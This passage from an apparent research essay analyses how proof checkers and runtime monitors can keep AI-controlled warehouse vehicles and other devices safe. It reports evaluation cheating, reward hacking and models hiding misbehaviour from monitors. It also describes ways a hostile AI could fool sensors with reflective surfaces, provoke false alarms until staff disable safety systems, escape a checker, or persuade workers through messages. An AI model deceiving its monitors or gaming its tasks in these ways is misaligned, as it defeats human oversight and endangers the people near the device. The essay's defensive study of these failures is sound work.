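The instruction made Opus 4.6 *more* likely to cheat at computer use. In 2025, METR similarly found that a model's cheating rate rose from 80 to 95 per cent when it was asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended. Instructions alone are therefore a poor safeguard, though newer models seem to follow them better.

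Other evidence is less favourable. In AISI's tests, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training have a large influence. Anthropic's experience fits this. Some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and the habit spread to environments that did not reward it. Anthropic removed the environments at fault from later training. A warehouse simulator in which a misread scene earns approvals would have the same kind of fault, but its designers could remove the scene only if they knew about it.

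A low rate of visible cheating may also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR says it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. Rogero notes that models trained against showing signs of cheating in their written reasoning can learn to leave out the signs and still cheat. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

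Even a very low rate of attempts could be too high for a vehicle. A rate of 0.01 per cent would mean about a hundred attempts over the million decisions it makes in 28 hours of driving. Nobody knows whether the rate for physical tricks would be close to that, and most attempts might fail. But training would have to make such attempts extraordinarily rare before an operator could leave them out of the safety case.

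### An AI that only answers formal problems

Defenders of proof-gated action have a stronger reply, which is to use an AI whose reward depends only on whether its proof is valid. It receives a formal problem, such as whether driving on is safe from every distance between 1.6 m and 2.0 m, and returns a proof or nothing. It doesn't place pallets, choose routes or remember yesterday's problems. The causal diagram has no arrow from its decisions to the sensor error, so its reward gives it no reason to change the error. It can still influence the physical situation only through how long it takes to answer, which a fixed deadline can limit.

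This reply seems right about the prover, but something still has to decide where the vehicle goes and where the pallets stand. If a person or a simple fixed program does that, nothing in the system is searching for scenes the sensors misread, and only ordinary sensor error remains. If the operator uses another AI and trains it on completed deliveries, that AI has the incentive the prover lacks. Dividing the work between two systems also helps little if they are copies of one model that can exchange messages.

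Christiano and colleagues considered a similar solution for the SmartVault, which was to avoid AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted consequences. They worried that such systems might be so effective that someone would have a strong incentive to build them despite the risk. A warehouse operator has a mild form of the same incentive. A fixed timetable for pallets wastes some space and time, and an operator who lets an AI do the planning will get more deliveries from the same building. Whether this is safe depends on how far the device limits what the AI can affect.

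## Guarantees that allow for a hostile environment, and what they cost

The argument against relying on proof-gated action assumes that the proof does not guard against deception by the AI. The most direct way to add that protection is to prove that every approved action is safe even if sensor readings are wrong by up to a stated limit, which designers set much higher than the sensor's ordinary error.

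### Paying for caution with speed

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a sight line of 4 m. Its sensor reports a clear aisle up to that distance, and beyond it the aisle bends. With only the ordinary error of 0.2 m, the nearest possible obstacle is 3.8 m away. If somebody may also have made the reading too long by up to D metres, the obstacle could be at 3.8 − D. The vehicle reacts in 0.25 s and brakes at 2 m/s², so its top speed v follows from

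v × 0.25 + v²/4 = 3.8 − D

which gives

v = (−1 + √(1 + 16 × (3.8 − D))) / 2

| Deception allowed for (D) | Top speed | Time to cover 100 m | Reading at which the vehicle must have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 m/s | 29 s | 0.2 m |
| 0.6 m | 3.11 m/s | 32 s | 0.8 m |
| 2 m | 2.23 m/s | 45 s | 2.2 m |
| 3 m | 1.36 m/s | 74 s | 3.2 m |
| No limit | 0 | Never arrives | Any |

The mirror-like panel on the pallet lengthened the distance readings by 0.6 m. Allowing for errors of that size reduces the vehicle's speed by 9 per cent, which most operators would presumably accept. Allowing for errors of 3 m reduces it by 60 per cent. If the guarantee has to allow for errors of any size, the vehicle has to stay where it is.

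The distance in the last column may be a bigger problem for a warehouse than the lost speed. A vehicle that allows for 3 m of deception must stop before the reading falls below 3.2 m, so it can never get close enough to a pallet to pick it up. A better sensor with a 7 m sight line would restore the speed to 3.43 m/s, even allowing for 3 m of deception, but the vehicle would still have to stop 3.2 m short.

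The limit D also needs a justification. The panel added 0.6 m because a rack happened to stand that far away, but a beam leaving the panel at another angle could travel several metres along the aisle. An operator can justify a figure for D by measuring the aisle and controlling what stands in it. Multiplying the supplier's 0.2 m by five gives a larger number with no better evidence behind it, though it still makes the AI's search harder because small misreadings no longer help it.

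### Barrier functions with room for error

Control engineers have a general version of this calculation. A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to each state, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A safety filter then permits only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α grows with h and is zero when h is zero. The machine may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not go any further.

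This requires the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced it with an estimate that may be off by up to ε, and subtracted a penalty to make up for the error. Their condition on a command u is

(rate of change of h at the estimate) − ε × (A + B + C × |u|) ≥ −α(h at the estimate)

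A, B and C limit how fast the parts of the original condition can change as the state varies: A for the change in h that happens without any command, B for α(h), and C for the command's effect on h. If a command passes this stricter test at the estimate, it passes the original test at every state within ε of the estimate, including the true one.

For a simplified vehicle that can change speed instantly, let h be the distance to the pallet, and let α permit a speed of 1 m/s for each metre of distance. A and C are then zero, B is 1, and the condition becomes

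speed ≤ measured distance − ε

Suppose the pallet is 1.2 m away but the sensor reads 1.8 m. A filter that allows for 0.2 m of error permits 1.6 m/s, although the true distance justifies only 1.2 m/s. A filter that allows for 0.8 m of error permits 1.0 m/s, which is safe.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a real Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The Segway drove at 1 m/s toward a line it was not supposed to cross, in front of a wall of boxes. Under the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line but the Segway crossed it. Under a filter that allowed for 0.4 m of error, both stayed behind. The first run is a small physical example of a controller that fully satisfies its safety constraint on a false estimate. But the team chose 0.4 m by comparing the camera with a motion-capture system,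 and nobody was trying to fool the camera.

The guarantee needs a limit on the error at every point, whereas most analyses of machine learning, as Dean and colleagues note, deal with the average error. In one of their simulations, a program trained on 800 images estimated a Segway's position and tilt. The robust filter allowed for an error of 0.2, but the largest error in that run was 0.201, even without an adversary. The simulated Segway still stayed safe. Dean and colleagues also work out how densely a designer must collect calibration data around each state, with more data where small errors matter most. This fills gaps in ordinary data, but an AI that arranges the scene can produce situations the calibration never included.

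### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

A device can also monitor itself for signs of trouble while it runs, and switch to a simpler controller when it finds them. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *Certified Control* describes as a complex controller running alongside a simple, carefully built one. The designer defines a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The machine has to switch controllers before it leaves the recovery region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet even though no controller can prevent the crash.

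They also describe a case in which such a system worked. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system works the same way whoever or whatever is flying the plane. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback but can leave the main controller unverified, which makes the design attractive when that controller is an untrusted AI.

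In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed how to derive the monitor automatically from a verified model, with a proof that the safety theorem applies to the current run whenever the monitor's condition holds. Fulton and Platzer distinguish two kinds of ModelPlex monitor. A controller monitor checks that the model permits the command, for instance that enough distance remains for the vehicle to speed up and still stop. A model monitor checks that the latest readings fit the model's physics, for instance that the distance to a stationary pallet shrinks at the vehicle's speed.

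If the readings don't fit the model, the device carries out its fallback action. ModelPlex guarantees that this action is safe only if the real system departs from the model by no more than a known amount, so the designer again has to find and justify a figure like D.

In a learning method that Fulton and Platzer review, a monitor restricts the AI to proven commands while the sensor readings fit the model. Once they stop fitting, the AI may choose any action, because no command has a proof that still applies. A refined version rewards the AI for bringing the readings back into line with the model. That seems reasonable for a learner that has strayed by accident, but a hostile AI could escape the checker by making the readings contradict the model. A proof-gated device should therefore brake when the readings stop fitting the model.

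### Why a deceived monitor may raise no alarm

A model monitor has no access to the true state, so it cannot check the readings against it. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore uses a weaker test, which accepts two successive readings if *some* true state within the sensor's error could have led from the first to the second. This is the right test for a sensor that stays within its stated error, and the paper's proofs assume "non-faulty sensors". But a deception passes if it imitates any scene the model allows, as the pallet with the mirror does.

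Slow changes can also pass the monitor. If it compares only neighbouring readings and the sensor's error is at most Δ, the true value can stray from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. For the warehouse sensor, that is 2.4 m after five readings. Mitsch and Platzer fix this by having the monitor carry forward a summary of all earlier readings, which exposes a gradual drift but not a constant error present from the first reading.

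A separate safety system does not help much if it gets its information from the same source as the system it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, every safety check that uses its output misses the pedestrian too. They describe the fatal 2018 Uber accident in Arizona, in which the car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 s before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never established which way she was going. A check like the one in *Certified Control* would not have needed to classify her, but it would still have needed correct distances.

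Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when a monitor can tolerate corrupted readings. An AI balances the load between cells in a mobile phone network, and the monitor relies partly on reports from handsets that an attacker may own. Without measurement noise, a monitor that steps in only when the load has really left a set region can keep the network safe against q corrupted channels if any two states that differ *in a way that matters for safety* give different readings on more than 2q channels. The condition is also necessary if the AI can steer the network into the states that the readings fail to tell apart. Fawzi and colleagues needed the same for every pair of different states. The weaker requirement also makes sense for the vehicle, because it only has to establish that the pallet is beyond its stopping distance.

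When the condition fails, a monitor must sometimes stop a safe system or miss an unsafe one, as with the mirror in the aisle. Al-Eryani simulated both cases on a network that was safe while its load stayed within 1 unit of the target. One monitor accepted whichever explanation suited the attacker, never switched to the fallback, and let the load drift 52.9 units from the target. Another switched as soon as any state that fitted the readings came near the limit. It kept the load within 0.58 units of the target, but it lets an attacker trigger the fallback at will.

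A few channels that the attacker can't falsify may be more useful than many falsifiable ones. In Al-Eryani's example, three trusted counters inside the base stations raised the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate from two to six, which was all of the untrusted channels. Pressure plates in the warehouse floor might serve as trusted channels, since a mirror doesn't change a pallet's weight.

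A monitor given false inputs can also do harm by stepping in when it shouldn't. The F-16's engineers had to ensure that a faulty navigation unit could not cause the system to roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground. They required the system to stay off when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. This prevents the accident, but it also means an adversary can switch the protection off by causing a detectable fault.

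Needless interventions, even harmless ones, may lead people to turn a safety system off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single needless pull-up. A warehouse crew whose vehicles keep stopping for imaginary obstacles may well turn off the checker too, and an AI could provoke these false alarms to get that result.

### Shorter permissions and somewhere safe to stop

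Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying only a short stretch of the AI's behaviour at a time, so that errors in the model of how things move have little time to build up. If each permission lasts 0.1 s and the brakes engage unless a new one arrives, an unexpected forklift approaching at 1 m/s gets only 0.1 m closer before the next reading.

Each permission must still leave the vehicle able to stop. A new reading every 0.1 s corrects errors in the prediction, but it can't correct a false 0.6 m that appears in every reading, so the vehicle gets ten mistaken permissions a second instead of one.

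Short permissions and fallback controllers both assume that a safe state exists and that the device can reach it. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *viability* for the requirement that no approved action use up the last safe option. For the warehouse vehicle, the safe state is standing still with the brakes on. An aircraft has nothing so simple. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Fukushima to point out that shutting down a nuclear plant may take expert operators as well as automation. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback controller to have more power over the system than the AI it replaces, since otherwise it may be unable to undo what the AI has done. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the usual requirement that engineers verify the fallback controller in advance and relies on checks at run time. For the vehicle, those checks would depend on the same sensors.

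Standing still is not always safe either. An AI that can force a stop at any time can choose where the vehicle stops, perhaps in front of a fire exit. The specification therefore has to limit where the vehicle may be, as well as how close it may come to objects.

### Making the AI prove that it leaves the sensors alone

The AI gets most of its influence over the sensors from actions that the checker has approved. So the operator could demand a further proof for each of those actions. Before a forklift puts down a pallet, the AI would have to prove something like this:

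*After this action, every reading that a vehicle can take from any permitted position will be within 0.2 m of the true distance.*

Each proof that an action will keep the sensors accurate relies only on readings taken before that action, so the argument isn't circular. If the sensors are accurate at the start of the shift and every action keeps them accurate, they stay accurate throughout. The same reasoning applies to the platform's weight limit.

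Proving the statement directly would take a model of how light reflects from every surface in the building. It is more practical to test pallets and positions in advance and list the permitted ones, so that the AI has to prove only that its action is on the list. With 500 pallets and 40 bays, there are 20,000 ways to put down one pallet, and testing them all at one a minute would take two weeks. But light can reflect from one pallet to another, so pairs need testing too. There are almost 200 million ways to put down two pallets, and testing those would take about 370 years. The operator would need a rule that makes each pallet harmless whatever stands next to it, such as wrapping everything in matt film.

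The checker must then verify that the forklift is really carrying a wrapped pallet. Scanning a barcode isn't enough, because it identifies only the label and not the surface. The check is probably best done in an inspection booth at the loading dock, with fixed lighting and a person in charge, where the AI cannot influence how the pallet is presented. After that, anything that touches the wrapping must be gated too.

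Much of the AI's influence would bypass this scheme because it acts through people. An AI that writes to staff can ask someone to lean a mirrored wardrobe door against a rack for a moment, and one that orders stock can choose a supplier who uses shiny packaging. Neither action involves a gated device. For the checker to cover such messages, the specification would have to predict what people do after reading them, and nobody has a trustworthy model of that. The operator can instead restrict messages to a fixed form, such as "take pallet 4471 to bay 12", which leaves the AI no room to persuade anyone and lets the checker treat the message as if the AI were moving the pallet itself. This remedy doesn't work for an AI with ordinary access to email.

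Ungated machines are the other gap. A cleaning robot may polish a panel, a visiting lorry may park with its chrome facing the aisle, or a roller door may let in low sunlight. A single ungated machine can spoil the readings that all the gated ones rely on, whereas in Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a terrorist who needs an AI chip, a DNA synthesiser and a drone, a single working gate stops the attack. Gating the AI's influence is therefore plausible in a closed warehouse where one operator controls everything that moves, but hardly plausible on a public road.

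### Devices that need little sensing

It may be better to avoid the problem by choosing devices whose safety doesn't depend on sensing their surroundings. Omohundro's DNA synthesiser, for example, makes only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Checking an order against the list requires no proofs about biology, and rearranging objects in the laboratory can't change whether the order is on it.

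The drawback is that the machine refuses almost everything. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, and a researcher with a useful new one has to wait for the board's approval. The board also becomes the obvious target, because an AI that can't deceive the checker might still write a persuasive application for a sequence whose danger the members don't recognise.

Similarly, a lock that checks credentials sends a random number to the visitor's card, the card signs it, and the lock opens if the signature is valid. Engineers can prove that the lock's program follows this rule, but the proof doesn't cover who is holding the card.

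Vehicles can also be made to rely less on their sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task until a simple guard is good enough, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so that it no longer has to recognise cars and pedestrians. They also recommend geofences for unmanned aircraft, which need only a conventional navigation system, but satellite signals can be counterfeited, so geofences are a weaker choice against an adversary. The F-16's system uses a stored map of the terrain, so it has to work out the plane's position but doesn't have to detect the mountains. A warehouse could likewise keep a map of its racks and use the range sensor only for things that move.

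An operator might also make collisions harmless. A 200 kg vehicle carries 400 joules at 2 m/s but only 4 at 0.2 m/s. At the lower speed, with padding and a weak motor, it could bump into a pallet or a person without causing injury, so it would need no range sensor. However, it would take more than eight minutes to cover 100 m.

None of these devices is free of physical premises:

| Device | What the checker relies on | What remains assumed about the physical world |
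|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser with an approved list | The ordered sequence | The machine makes the sequence in its memory and no other |
| Lock that checks credentials | A signed reply from a card | The bolt and door hold, and the right person has the card |
| Vehicle on a fenced track | A switch on the gate | The fence has no gaps, and nobody was inside when the gate closed |
| Slow, padded vehicle | A limit built into the motor | The limit holds, and the load isn't heavier than planned |

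An inspector can check most of these by examining the device once and sealing it, or by walking around a fence. The AI does not rearrange them as it works, as it does the pallets in the aisle, so evidence gathered on Monday is still useful on Friday. This holds for the fenced track only while the AI has no part in maintaining the fence or deciding who goes inside.
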